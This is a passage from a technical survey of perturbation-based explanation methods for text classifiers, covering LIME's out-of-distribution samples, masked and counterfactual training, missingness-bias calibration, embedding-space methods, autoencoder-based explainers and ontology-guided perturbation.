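Hase and colleagues raise the main objection to the argument themselves. A user wants to explain one trained classifier, and its output clearly changed because somebody removed a word. The output of 0.0 on "not" may be an accident, but this classifier does produce it. Asking what the output would have been if the sample had resembled the training data means asking about a different classifier, trained on different data.

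Hase and colleagues use the idea of social misalignment, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg. An explanation is socially misaligned if it conveys a different kind of information from what people expect. Hase and colleagues suggest that people who hear that a word was "important" expect to learn how the model has learned to treat that word as evidence. They don't expect the attribution to depend on a random seed or on a technical setting that the developer chose for other reasons. The more it depends on such things, the more it misleads them, even if the calculation is correct.

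The reply is that the attribution is true, but the way people will understand it is a problem. The reply therefore depends on an assumption about users, for which the paper gives a plausible account but no survey. An engineer testing how a spam filter reacts to damaged messages wants the same facts that a customer asking about a rejected message would find irrelevant.

The random seed influences how a network treats ordinary texts, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge. If an unlucky seed made a classifier rely on "Host", a good explanation should show this. The seed's influence is a defect only when it enters the explanation through samples that have no bearing on the texts the classifier will process.

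The two copies of the "not bad" classifier agree on every text that a user could plausibly submit, but LIME gives them explanations with opposite signs. At least one explanation must therefore be a poor guide to how the classifier treats real reviews. This supports the argument without assuming anything about what people expect.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) warn in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that a dishonest developer could exploit the same gap to hide a model's use of race or gender from explainers of this kind. The model would only have to behave differently on the artificial samples than on real inputs. The explanation would then accurately describe its behaviour on the artificial samples, but not how it treats real customers.

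### How much accuracy the samples cost

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) measured how much accuracy BERT classifiers lose on altered texts. SST contains sentences from film reviews, e-SNLI is a version of SNLI with human explanations, and MultiRC has questions about longer passages.

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Accuracy on full texts | Loss with one token deleted | Loss on LIME's samples |
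|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20 | 87.83% | 3.52 points | 16.38 points |
| e-SNLI | 24 | 90.92% | 4.92 points | 25.74 points |
| MultiRC | 299 | 69.10% | 1.10 points | 17.85 points |

Deleting one token lowers accuracy by only one to five points. *Noiser* (2025) warns that even minor token substitutions can push a text out of distribution and disrupt predictions, but the small loss suggests that single deletions rarely do this. Pham and colleagues use the result to question whether leave-one-out needs realistic samples at all. LIME's samples do much more harm, reducing accuracy on MultiRC to about 51%, roughly chance level for a yes-or-no question.

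The losses in accuracy overstate the problem in two ways. Accuracy counts all samples equally, while LIME gives the most damaged ones little weight. Some of the supposed errors are also correct predictions. If deletion turns "not bad" into "bad", a classifier that switches to "negative" is right about the new text but wrong according to the old label.

There is also an innocent reason for lower accuracy, which is that a text with half its words missing contains less information. A person would make more mistakes too. Hase and colleagues separated the effect of losing words from the effect of how the words are removed. They compared five methods:

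- deleting the token, so that the text becomes shorter, as LIME does by default;
- putting the mask token in its place;
- replacing its embedding with zeros;
- masking attention, so that the rest of the network ignores the token but all other tokens keep their positions;
- marginalising, which means averaging the predictions over words that a language model suggests for the gap.

They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and on SST-2, a two-class version of the film-review data, and removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. The choice of tokens didn't depend on the method, so the missing words couldn't explain a difference in accuracy.

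The mask token and attention masking did best. BERT and RoBERTa learn to fill in mask tokens during pretraining, which probably helps. Deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than attention masking, and zeros were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token. The gap between removal methods can thus be as large as a good part of the loss that Pham and colleagues measured.

Marginalising was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, although its samples look the most natural. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because marginalising was so slow that Hase and colleagues used only one random removal per text, whereas they took a majority vote over ten for each of the other four methods. Natural replacements can also change the meaning. If a language model replaces "great" with "terrible", a sensible answer from the classifier is marked wrong. Low accuracy is a reasonable sign of unfamiliar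 input if the method adds no new words, but new words make it much less reliable.

### A random search that beats LIME

If classifiers react oddly to fragments, scores based on fragments should be easy to exploit. Hase and colleagues tested this with sufficiency, the drop in probability after keeping only the top-ranked words. They gave each explainer about 1,000 queries to the classifier, including a random search that tried random sets of words and kept the one with the best score.

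Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. LIME did better on comprehensiveness (the drop after removing the top-ranked words), winning seven of ten comparisons by up to 7.49 points.

This result overstates LIME's weakness, because random search chose its words using the evaluation score itself, while LIME fit a surrogate without using that score. More interestingly, random search reached a sufficiency of −1.54 points on SNLI, where zero would mean that no confidence was lost. The classifier was therefore more confident about the chosen fragments than about the full texts, even though the fragments had at most half of the words and sometimes only a twentieth.

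Hase and colleagues repeated the search on classifiers whose training had included texts with missing words. The sufficiency score was much worse, at 15.38 points. The perfect scores on the ordinary classifiers had come largely from fragments that happened to trigger high confidence, much like "did" in the question about Tesla. An explainer can therefore score well by finding such fragments, so LIME's worse scores are not strong evidence against it.

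### Training on texts with missing words

The obvious fix is to train the classifier on such texts. For every text in a training batch, Hase and colleagues add a copy with the same label but with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random. They call this counterfactual training.

For BERT on SNLI, it raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. The differences between deletion, mask tokens and the other removal methods almost disappeared. On complete texts, the classifiers lost an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, with losses ranging from zero to about 1.5 points.

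The retrained classifiers did better than ordinary ones with the same amount of text, so lost information can't explain all the ordinary classifiers' mistakes. Some of the improvement may still come from shortcuts. Training a network to classify from a tenth of a sentence favors learning which single words go with which label, and SNLI contains many such words.

This training also gives the model's output on a fragment a definite meaning. The usual training loss is lowest when the output matches the share of each label among the training texts that deletion could reduce to that fragment. After enough training, the output for "not" is roughly the share of positive reviews among those that deletion can reduce to "not". The model has learned this output from data, so it no longer depends much on the seed.

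Feng and colleagues trained their networks to be as uncertain as possible on reduced texts. Accuracy on normal texts barely changed, and input reduction now shortened one question to "spend Astor money on?" instead of "did". When people answered the reduced questions about paragraphs, their scores rose from 32 to 52 out of 100. Training on randomly shortened texts did not bring this improvement, so it depended on using the specific fragments that had misled the network.

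The two approaches can lead to different explanations. Suppose 30% of the reviews that can be reduced to "not" by deleting words are positive. Counterfactual training would bring the classifier's output for "not" to about 0.3, making the coefficient of "bad" in "not bad" 0.40 − (0.3 + 0.5)/2 = 0. Training for uncertainty would bring the output to 0.5, making the coefficient −0.10. Each coefficient depends on a deliberate choice about what a classifier should output when the text contains too little information.

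Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, developed a more thorough version of this training for RoBERTa. The procedure leaves half of each batch intact and masks a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, in each text of the other half. The initial training of BERT-type models normally masks only 12% or 15% of tokens, and the ordinary fine-tuning that turns them into classifiers may erase what they learned about the mask token.

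Masked fine-tuning did not reduce accuracy on complete texts across 16 datasets, though it took up to about twice as many passes through the data and sometimes failed to converge on two artificial reasoning tasks. Madsen and colleagues then masked every token, which leaves the text's length as the only information. A sensible classifier should still do at least as well as one that always predicts the most common class. Classifiers with masked fine-tuning met this standard, but ordinary ones did not.

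A statistical test gave similar results. It compared the network's activations for a masked text with those for a separate sample of masked texts. Ordinary classifiers failed the test on most datasets. With masked fine-tuning, the test found almost no sign of unfamiliar input, though such a test can't prove that there is no difference.

Madsen and colleagues also found that methods which mask words gave the most faithful explanations. On SST-2, they measured how much faster accuracy fell when they masked the top-ranked words than when they masked random ones. Leave-one-out scored 51.6, against 31.8 for the best gradient method, but the test also masks words, which gives leave-one-out an advantage. Madsen and colleagues made no comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, because they consider the measurement invalid for classifiers that can't handle masks. It is therefore plausible that the training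 improved the explanations, but the study doesn't show this directly.

Unlike remove-and-retrain, masked fine-tuning lets developers test the classifier that people actually use, but they have to train it this way from the start. LIME also has to use mask tokens in its samples, because masked fine-tuning prepares a model for those and not for shortened texts. Neither method helps someone who can only query another company's classifier.

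### Correcting the outputs of a finished model

Sridhar and colleagues propose a remedy for finished models. They study missingness bias, a systematic shift towards certain classes when parts of the input are missing. They measure it by comparing the share p′ of each class among the predictions for altered inputs with its share p for the originals:

bias = Σ p′ · log(p′ / p), summed over the classes.

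The bias is zero when a classifier labels the same share of complete and damaged reviews negative. If it labels 50% of complete reviews negative but 80% of damaged ones, the bias is 0.8 · log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 with natural logarithms.

The measure assumes that removing words at random should leave these shares unchanged, which isn't always true. If a few words such as "winner" mark a message as spam, a filter should find less spam once many of those words are gone.

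The correction, called MCal, applies a linear formula to the model's raw class scores. It learns the formula from pairs of complete and altered inputs, so that the corrected prediction for the altered input matches the model's prediction for the complete one. With four classes it has only 20 numbers to learn, and the fitting can't get stuck in a false optimum because there are none. Because the bias grows with the share of missing words, Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate formula for each level of missing words.

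They also tested MCal on text. The language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered multiple-choice questions from medical exams in which a meaningless placeholder replaced up to 90% of the words. MCal reduced the bias, as it did for medical images and tables. They conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial distortion of the outputs, and that correcting it doesn't require expensive retraining.

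For text, this shows that the shift in class proportions is easy to correct, but the reported improvement in LIME and SHAP explanations comes from brain scans. MCal also can't correct chance errors on individual samples, because two samples with the same raw scores and the same level of damage get the same correction, whatever words they contain. The attributions also describe the corrected model, which differs slightly from the one that produced the decision.

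### Large language models as classifiers

The term "out-of-distribution" is harder to apply to a large language model that classifies texts on instruction, without special training for the task. Its training data include fragments, typing errors and lists of keywords, so "movie bad" differs little from text it was trained on. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this, since random edits changed the top-ranked word much less often for larger language models than for BERT-type classifiers.

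*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that altered texts cause other problems with these models. An unnatural text can provoke a response unrelated to the task, such as a refusal. For example, deleting words might turn "I could kill for another slice of this cake" into "I could kill". If the model declines to classify that sample and the software records a probability of zero for "positive", LIME treats the refusal as evidence that "slice" and "cake" made the review positive. This error is systematic because it occurs whenever particular words are missing.

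The other problem is that a model may answer a medical question correctly from stored knowledge, even when most of the question is gone. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that a test based on masking would then count an explanation that cites words in the question as unfaithful. Low attributions from LIME would be correct in such a case, since the output didn't depend on those words, but the user would learn little from them about where the answer came from.

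### Which errors reach the attributions

Some errors on the samples distort LIME's result more than others, and we can use the linear fit to identify which ones matter.

Suppose that removing any word lowers the probability of "positive" by an extra 0.01. If we ignore the small ridge penalty, LIME then adds 0.01 to every coefficient. The words keep their order from most positive to most negative, but a word with a true coefficient of −0.005 now appears slightly positive. A general bias of this kind, which MCal corrects, can reverse the signs of weak words while barely changing strong ones.

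Errors unrelated to particular words mostly cancel out. If the output on every sample were wrong by about 0.2 in a random direction, LIME's 4,999 samples would reduce the resulting error in a coefficient to about 0.01 for a text with a few dozen distinct words. The errors don't average out this way in a very short text. "Not bad" has only four versions, so drawing more samples just repeats the same four errors.

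Errors are harmful when they go with particular words, such as an odd output whenever "not" remains but the word it negates is missing. Drawing more samples only makes LIME reproduce these errors more precisely. They are most likely where words depend closely on each other, as in negations and idioms, and where the classifier was trained only on complete, well-formed texts. An explanation is fairly safe from them when it concerns a single strong word in a long review, or when the classifier is a bag-of-words model trained on texts of many lengths.

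A user can make two quick checks before trusting an explanation. The first is to query the classifier with an empty or fully masked text and compare the prediction with the class frequencies. If the classifier gives "negative" a 95% probability for a text with no words, its predictions on small fragments are probably distorted too. The second is to run LIME twice, once deleting words and once replacing them with a placeholder. If the weight of "bad" changes sign between the two runs, and the difference is larger than the variation between repeated runs with the same removal method, the sign depends on how LIME removed the words, and the user shouldn't rely on it.

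## Changing embeddings instead of words

Neural classifiers seem to offer an alternative to LIME's whole-word deletions, because the numbers in an embedding can change by any amount, however small. An explainer could keep the words, shift their embeddings slightly and record the output, just as one can query a stroke model at a blood pressure of 140.1.

Such an explainer has to feed vectors directly into the network, so it can't be used on a classifier that accepts only strings. The larger problem is what the shifted vectors mean. In an invented example with two numbers per word, let "good" be (2, 1), "bad" (2, −1) and "table" (0, 0). Then lower the second number of "good":

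| New vector | Distance to "good" | Distance to "bad" | Distance to "table" | Nearest word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.6) | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.09 | good |
| (2, −0.2) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.01 | bad |

The classifier returns a probability for (2, 0.6), but no text contains that vector. Mapping it to the nearest word gives "good" again, which undoes the change, while mapping (2, −0.2) gives "bad". Even if the second number falls from 1 to −1 in small steps, the nearest word changes only once, from "good" to its opposite, when the number passes zero.

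In the example, "good" is closer to "bad" (distance 2) than to "table" (2.24). In real embeddings, too, opposites are often closer together than unrelated words, because training gives similar embeddings to words that occur in similar contexts. People write "the soup was good" and "the soup was bad", but not "the soup was table". Opposites usually differ in one respect and agree in all others, so they fit into the same sentences.

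Training the embeddings on the classification task can separate the opposites. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny et al., 2021) does this with sentiment data. The training pulls together words that signal the same class, so closeness reflects a word's effect on the class more than its meaning. "Good" and "bad" move apart, but "delicious" and "hilarious" may become neighbours because both signal a positive review.

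### Random noise on embeddings

The simplest method adds random noise to the embeddings and fits a linear model to the outputs, as LIME does after deleting words. If the noise is small, the linear model's coefficients approach the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the embeddings. *Noiser* also adds bounded noise to the embeddings.

Suppose a classifier's probability of "positive" for a one-word text is 0.5 plus 0.4 times the second number of the embedding. "Good" then gets 0.9, "table" 0.5 and "bad" 0.1. An explainer that adds noise to the embedding of "good" gets a coefficient of 0 for the first number and 0.4 for the second. These coefficients correctly measure the classifier's sensitivity at this point, but a reader can do little with them because the numbers in an embedding have no names and a real model has hundreds of them per word.

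Getting one attribution per word also requires choosing how to combine the coefficients. One option is to use the length of the gradient, but this is 0.4 for all three words, so "table" would matter as much as "good". Another is to multiply each coefficient by the corresponding number in the word's embedding and add the products. This gives 0.4 for "good", −0.4 for "bad" and 0 for "table". These scores look much better, but they compare each word with the vector (0, 0), which represents a word only because this example puts "table" there.

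### Straight paths between embeddings

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, makes the comparison explicit. The user picks a baseline x′, often all zeros or the mask token, and the method moves in a straight line from x′ to the real embeddings x. It adds up the gradient along the way:

attribution of a word = Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt,

where j runs over the numbers in that word's embedding. The attributions of all words add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. An all-zero baseline is a doubtful choice for BERT, whose accuracy Hase and colleagues found to suffer badly from zero vectors.

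The total is easy to interpret, but its division among the words depends on vectors that no text can produce. Take "not bad" again, and let a and b rise from 0 to 1 as the embeddings of "not" and "bad" move from the baseline to their real values. Assume that the baseline acts like a missing word. One classifier with the familiar outputs of 0.7, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 is

f = 0.5 − 0.1a − 0.4b + 0.7ab.

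Integrated gradients gives "not" +0.25 and "bad" −0.05, the same as SHAP. Replacing the last term with 0.7a³b changes these attributions to +0.425 and −0.225, even though the two classifiers agree whenever a and b are 0 or 1 and so score all four versions of the review the same. The difference comes entirely from mixtures of word and baseline, which don't correspond to any text a person could type.

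Some later methods keep the path closer to real words. Sanyal and Ren's discretized integrated gradients (2021) bends the path so that the intermediate points lie near the embeddings of actual words. A path from "table" to "good" might pass close to "decent", which a reader can make sense of. Each number in the embedding vector must still move steadily from its starting value to its final one, so the method adjusts the vectors of the words it chooses. As a result, the points usually lie near words instead of on them.

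Enguehard's sequential integrated gradients (2023) moves one word at a time and leaves the others intact. In the example, both classifiers then give "not" 0.6 and "bad" 0.3, which are the leave-one-out scores. They match because, when only one word moves, its attributions add up to the difference in the classifier's output between the two ends of its path, so the unreadable vectors in between no longer affect the word's total. The result is clearer because the method again compares two inputs, one with the word and one with the baseline in its place.

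### Regions around a word

La Malfa and colleagues use regions of embedding space to guarantee a decision. They look for the cheapest set of words E such that the prediction stays the same however the embeddings of all other words move within their regions. With M for the classifier and B_E for everything the text can become while E stays fixed, the condition is

M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ in B_E.

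If every word has the same weight, the result is the shortest such explanation. Two programs for verifying neural networks, Marabou and Neurify, either prove the condition or produce a counterexample. Each counterexample narrows the search, because a valid explanation must contain at least one of the words changed in that counterexample.

The result depends on the shape of the regions. One option is a ball, which contains all vectors within a distance ε of the word's embedding. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the shortest explanation at ε = 0.1 is already the entire review, so it doesn't single out any words. A reader also can't tell what 0.1 means, since a ball of that size may contain no other words or hundreds, depending on the scale of the embeddings. La Malfa and colleagues note that research on the robustness of text classifiers has largely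 replaced such balls with regions based on real word substitutions.

Their preferred region is the smallest box that contains the k nearest words. In the two-dimensional example, the box around all three words runs from 0 to 2 in the first coordinate and from −1 to 1 in the second. It includes (0, 1) and (0, −1), points that don't correspond to any word.

A proof that the prediction never changes within such boxes therefore covers every combination of the nearby words. A failed proof is harder to interpret, because the counterexample may use a vector like (0, 1). The explanation then has to include another word, even though no real substitution would have changed the decision.

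This matters for the comparison with Anchors, which looks for words that keep the prediction the same in almost all altered texts. On film reviews, its explanations for a fully connected network held for 99.6% of altered texts on average, but only 12.5% of the explanations passed the test with boxes, and none did for a convolutional network. Explanations based on samples therefore offer no guarantee, though Anchors was never presented as offering one. The figures don't measure how often real replacement words would break the explanations.

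The method can still reveal faults in a classifier. A network classified "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative, and the robust explanation pointed to "not", which the network evidently treated as a bad sign rather than part of a double negation. La Malfa and colleagues also call a decision biased if every robust explanation must include certain words, such as the names of a film's makers. In one of their two examples, the box had to cover the 375 nearest words before the decision met this definition. A box that large probably contains a lot of space that matches no word, so the claim of bias would be more convincing if substituting a real name changed the decision.

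The experiments used small networks and 40 texts of at most 100 words. The method also needs full access to the network, so it cannot explain a black-box model.

### Turning the numbers back into text

An explainer can also perturb a text numerically by using an autoencoder. The encoder turns the whole text into a point in a latent space, and the decoder turns any such point into a text. The explainer moves the point slightly, decodes it and gives the classifier the resulting text. The explainer therefore needs no access to the classifier's internals, and a reader can inspect every sample.

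Lampridis and colleagues built their explainer, xspells, on this idea. They use a variational autoencoder, whose training spreads texts through the latent space, leaving few empty regions where the decoder would produce nonsense.

1. Encode the text as a list of 500 or 768 numbers, depending on the autoencoder.
2. Draw 600 random points in the latent space and keep the 200 closest to the text.
3. Decode these points into texts.
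4. Query the classifier for the class of each decoded text.
5. Fit a decision tree that predicts the class from the latent numbers. This step follows LORE, an explainer for tables.
6. Return five exemplars, which are decoded texts of the same class that reach the same leaf of the tree as the original, and five counter-exemplars from the other class.
7. List the most frequent words in each group.

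In the paper's illustration, a classifier labels "the stupid brown fox" as hate speech. The exemplars include "stupid red dog", and the counter-exemplars include "lovely brown cat". A reader can guess from these that "stupid" mattered and the animal didn't. The counter-exemplars also contain words not in the original.

To avoid five near-identical counter-exemplars, xspells can choose a set S that maximises

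(number of candidates close to a member of S) − λ · (total distance of S from the original).

The first term rewards variety, and the second rewards closeness. Choosing the members one at a time gives a result whose quality has a proven lower bound.

The method depends heavily on the quality of the autoencoder. Lampridis and colleagues measured reconstruction error as the average cosine distance between the TF-IDF vectors of a text and its decoded version. An error of 0 means the same words in the same proportions, and 1 means no words in common. They first trained an autoencoder on the texts to be explained, which is the best case. A more realistic autoencoder, trained on other texts, had errors of up to 0.96, so they replaced it with Optimus, which was pretrained on Wikipedia.

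| Dataset | Error, best case | Error, Optimus | Fidelity of xspells | Fidelity of LIME (random forest / neural network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.71 / 0.37 |
| Film reviews | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.40 / 0.21 |
| YouTube comments | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.27 / 0.27 |
| Political statements | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.41 / 0.50 |
| Questions | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.52 / 0.37 |

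Fidelity here is the share of samples on which the surrogate and the classifier agree.

A good paraphrase may share no words with the original, so an error of 0.95 isn't necessarily a failure. Lampridis and colleagues say that Optimus keeps the meaning and varies the wording, but their examples only partly support this. For "Check out this video on youtube", it produced "check out my black dubstep video", which is recognisably the same kind of spam. For the film review "you can practically hear george orwell turning over", one exemplar was "a charmer from belgium". For "What is money made of", the exemplars included "how many acres of space does a tennis ball occupy".

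When so much changes at once, the reader learns little from comparing exemplars with counter-exemplars. The classifier gave the money question and the tennis question the same class, but this may have nothing to do with money.

### Why high fidelity proves little here

The tree's fidelity is less impressive than it looks because it is measured on the same points that trained the tree. A tree without a depth limit can keep splitting until every leaf contains a single class. It could do this for 200 distinct points even if their labels were shuffled. Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023) make the same point about depth in *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* to explain why xspells reached a fidelity of 1.000 in all their tests.

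LIME's figures in the table are also suspicious. These classifiers have two classes, so a surrogate that always predicted the more common one would agree with the classifier at least half the time. A fidelity of 0.21 is far lower, which suggests a problem with the measurement or with how the test converted the output of LIME's linear model into a class. In the 2023 tests, on other reviews, LIME's fidelity was between 0.90 and 0.96.

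Even a tree with perfect fidelity on new samples would be hard to interpret, because its rules have the form "if the 17th latent number is above 0.3" and no reader knows what the 17th number stands for. Lampridis and colleagues describe decoding such rules into words as a challenging task for future work. The words that xspells lists are just the frequent ones in the selected texts, and the tree or the classifier may not rely on them.

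Cai and colleagues tested the words in each explanation by masking those marked as supporting the decision, strengthening or adding those marked as opposing it, and measuring how far the classifier's confidence fell. The average drop was 0.11 to 0.29 for xspells and 0.20 to 0.51 for LIME, which did better on all four combinations of dataset and classifier. Xspells gave the least useful words despite having the highest fidelity, though the test was somewhat unfair to it because word frequencies are a poor substitute for attributions.

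Lampridis and colleagues also tested whether a nearest-neighbour classifier, given a few exemplars and counter-exemplars, would put the original text in the same class as the black box did. Even with only one or two of each, it did so more often than when it was given random texts. The exemplars evidently carry information about the class. The test doesn't show whether people learn from them why the black box chose that class, and the paper says a user study is still needed.

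### Searching the latent space with landmarks

Part of the drift comes from random sampling, because almost all points are far apart in a space with many dimensions. Suppose points follow a standard normal distribution in each of 500 dimensions. Two random points are then about 31.6 apart on average, and the closest of 600 to a given point is still about 29 away, so keeping only the nearest 200 barely makes the neighbourhood local.

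Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi (2021), in *XPROAX*, object to both the random sampling and the tree in latent space. Their method uses real texts of the opposite class as landmarks.

1. Find the 25 texts closest to the original, in latent space, among those in a corpus of 20,000 that the classifier puts in the other class.
2. Pick two of these landmarks and move from one to the other in ten steps, decoding and classifying each point.
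3. From every point that is still in the other class, move in steps towards the original.
4. Keep the closest point of the other class as a new landmark, and repeat.
5. Fit a linear model to the closest samples of both classes, using the words of the decoded texts.

The second and third steps produce many samples near the boundary where the decision changes. The linear model works with words, so a reader can understand its coefficients as attributions. Some coefficients belong to words that aren't in the original text, which the paper calls extrinsic words.

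The review "fries are n't worth coming back" shows how extrinsic words can be useful. A random forest classified it as positive, and both LIME and XPROAX attributed this to "worth". XPROAX also reported "not" as a strongly negative extrinsic word, which suggests that the forest can use "not" but doesn't recognize "n't" as a negation. For the same review, xspells returned the counter-exemplar "every i may".

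For "the desserts were very bland", the 2023 version, called XPROA, included "sausage" and "rooms" among its negative extrinsic words. Cai and colleagues found fewer than 20 occurrences of each word in the training data, with "sausage" more than four times as common in negative reviews as in positive ones. The network had apparently learned this accidental association, and it classified the decoded text "the sausage were very good" as negative. LIME couldn't have found this fault because "sausage" wasn't in the review.

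XPROAX and XPROA depend on an autoencoder that reconstructs texts well and places similar texts close together. Cai and colleagues chose one that learns to restore damaged sentences. When they replaced it with a variational autoencoder of the same size and structure, the average drop in confidence shrank from 0.567 to 0.332. For "stay the hell away from this book", the variational version produced "where s roy with the rest?". A user who saw only the attributions would not know that the samples no longer mentioned the book.

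### Replacing the autoencoder with word counts

Because of this dependence, Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2024) object in *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing* that such methods explain one black box with another. They add that the generator may be more complicated than the classifier, since producing text usually takes more knowledge than classifying it.

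The objection needs a qualification, because the classifier's output for a text is a valid observation however the text was produced. The decoder's hidden workings affect which texts enter the neighbourhood, and so which outputs the surrogate is fitted to. A decoder that rarely writes "n't", for example, would leave the user with little evidence about that word.

Their alternative, XPROB, needs no neural generator. It takes the 80 texts of the other class with the most similar TF-IDF vectors and works the words of the original into them one by one. To place a word w, it looks for the position with the highest value of

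P(w | word before) · P(w | word after) / (penalty for the number of words replaced).

The probabilities come from counts in a corpus. If 200 texts contain "very" and 30 of them contain "very bland", the probability of "bland" after "very" is 0.15. This lets anyone trace why a particular sample exists. The edited texts go through the same process again until there are about 400, and a linear model then gives the attributions.

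The 2023 tests gave these average drops in confidence:

| Reviews and classifier | LIME | XPROA | XPROB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, random forest | 0.204 | 0.503 | 0.509 |
| Amazon, neural network | 0.343 | 0.567 | 0.610 |
| Yelp, random forest | 0.370 | 0.751 | 0.690 |
| Yelp, neural network | 0.506 | 0.827 | 0.819 |

The test puts LIME at a disadvantage by letting the other methods add extrinsic words. Inserting "worst" into a favourable review will lower almost any sentiment classifier's confidence, whether or not the attributions of the original words are right. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, but point out that xspells and another method could also add new words and did much worse. Choosing suitable words therefore takes some skill. The comparison would be cleaner if they also reported the drop from masking the original words alone.

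The near tie between XPROA and XPROB is more informative, since both can add words. XPROB's samples include "love this a story" and "the were very excellent desserts", which are as ungrammatical as many of LIME's. If XPROA succeeded mainly because its samples were fluent, XPROB should have done clearly worse. The new words and the concentration of samples near the decision boundary more likely explain XPROA's success.

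XPROB was also more stable. In 200 sets of five similar short restaurant reviews, where each set used the same adjective and noun, the adjective's attribution varied by an average of 0.082 with XPROB, 0.109 with LIME and 0.148 with the latent-space method. With BERT as the classifier, XPROB took about one second per explanation, compared with nine seconds for the latent-space method and 0.15 seconds for LIME. The texts in all these tests averaged about nine words, and LIME has the fewest distinct samples when texts are short.

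### Changing one attribute of a representation

Sometimes no edit of the text can make the desired change. For example, a user may want to know how a classifier would treat a document if the person it describes were of another gender, but the story makes sense only with the original gender. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (Lemberger and Saillenfest, 2024) instead changes the vector that an encoder such as BERT computes for the whole text.

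They first use labelled examples to find the few directions in which the vector carries linear information about the attribute. For an attribute with two values, this is a single direction among several hundred. They split the vector x into the part along those directions and the remainder x⊥. They keep the remainder and replace the other part with the value that a linear regression predicts for texts with the desired attribute z:

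new vector = (W(z) · x⊥ + b(z), x⊥).

In the two-dimensional example, with sentiment as the attribute, the second number holds all the information about sentiment. Changing "good" to negative would keep the first number at 2 and set the second to −1, the value for negative words, which gives exactly the vector for "bad". With real texts, the new vector usually matches no sentence, but unlike random noise, the change has a meaning. The classifier's response shows how its decision depends on one named attribute, which a reader can understand without seeing a text.

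The accuracy of the answer depends on how well the method separates the attribute from the rest of the embedding. Lemberger and Saillenfest remove the information that a linear predictor could use, so x⊥ may still contain traces of the old gender that only a more complex model could detect. The user also needs access to the classifier's internal representation and enough labelled texts for each value of the attribute. To test the method, Lemberger and Saillenfest built a dataset of artificial sentences in which the attribute is easy to edit, and compared the classifier's predictions for the altered vectors with its predictions for the rewritten sentences.

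## Changing meaning on purpose with ontologies and human editors

Lemberger and Saillenfest changed one attribute of a document, such as a person's gender, by editing the document's vector. An explainer can also make this kind of change in the text itself, where a reader can check it. A change chosen for its effect on meaning is called a semantic perturbation, and it can serve two aims.

One aim of editing a text is to change the words while keeping the meaning. If a spam filter's score falls when "free gift" becomes "complimentary present", the filter depends on how the offer is worded. The other aim is to change only one aspect of the meaning. If "rude waiter" becomes "friendly waiter", the change in a review's score measures how much the waiter's manners affect it. An edit can't achieve both aims. Replacing "rude" with "impolite", for example, keeps the meaning, so it can't show whether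 manners matter.

Choosing the right edit takes information that isn't in the text. To replace "cold", an explainer needs a list of related words such as "chilly", "unfriendly" and "warm". It also needs the sense of "cold" in that sentence, because "unfriendly" can replace it in "the waiter was cold" but not in "the soup was cold". The effect of an edit also depends on what is being described, since changing "cold" to "warm" makes a comment about soup more positive but a comment about beer more negative.

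An edit can also require changes elsewhere in the sentence. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter". If an edit makes the waiter friendly, "but" no longer makes sense, so the edited version uses "and" instead. Even a perfect synonym can change the correct class. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a passage but can change its correct class.

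### Treating linked words as one unit

An ontology is a formal description of a domain's concepts and the relations between them, so it can supply some of the missing knowledge. *Ontology-based Interpretable Machine Learning for Textual Data* (Lai, Phan and colleagues, 2020) adds one to LIME. The resulting method, OnML, explains a classifier that detects tweets about drug abuse. Its ontology groups 506 terms, including slang and street names, under concepts such as "Drug", "Abuse Behavior", "Symptom" and "Side Effect". Eighteen directed relations link the concepts.

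OnML works as follows.

1. Find the words of the text that occur in the ontology.
2. Join two of them into a tuple if a link leads from the concept of one to the concept of the other, they are in the same sentence, and they are close enough together.
3. Draw samples by deleting words at random, as LIME does, but keep or delete the words of a tuple together.
4. Fit a linear model to the classifier's outputs.
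5. Grow "anchor" phrases from starting words that the user supplies, such as "not", "no" and "without". The idea builds on the explainer Anchors, but OnML chooses its phrases differently.
6. Extract statements of the form subject, predicate, object with OLLIE, an existing program.
7. Merge the tuples, phrases and statements into a readable explanation.

Lai and colleagues illustrate the second step with a text of two sentences: "She uses orange juice and does not like weed" and "She knows that smoke causes addiction and headache". They set the distance limit to 3, which fits their results if the limit means at most three words in between.

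| Pair | Tuple? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| smoke, addiction | yes | linked concepts, one word in between |
| smoke, headache | yes | linked concepts, three words in between |
| addiction, headache | no | no link between "Side Effect" and "Symptom" |
| weed, smoke | no | different sentences |
| use, weed | no | six words in between |

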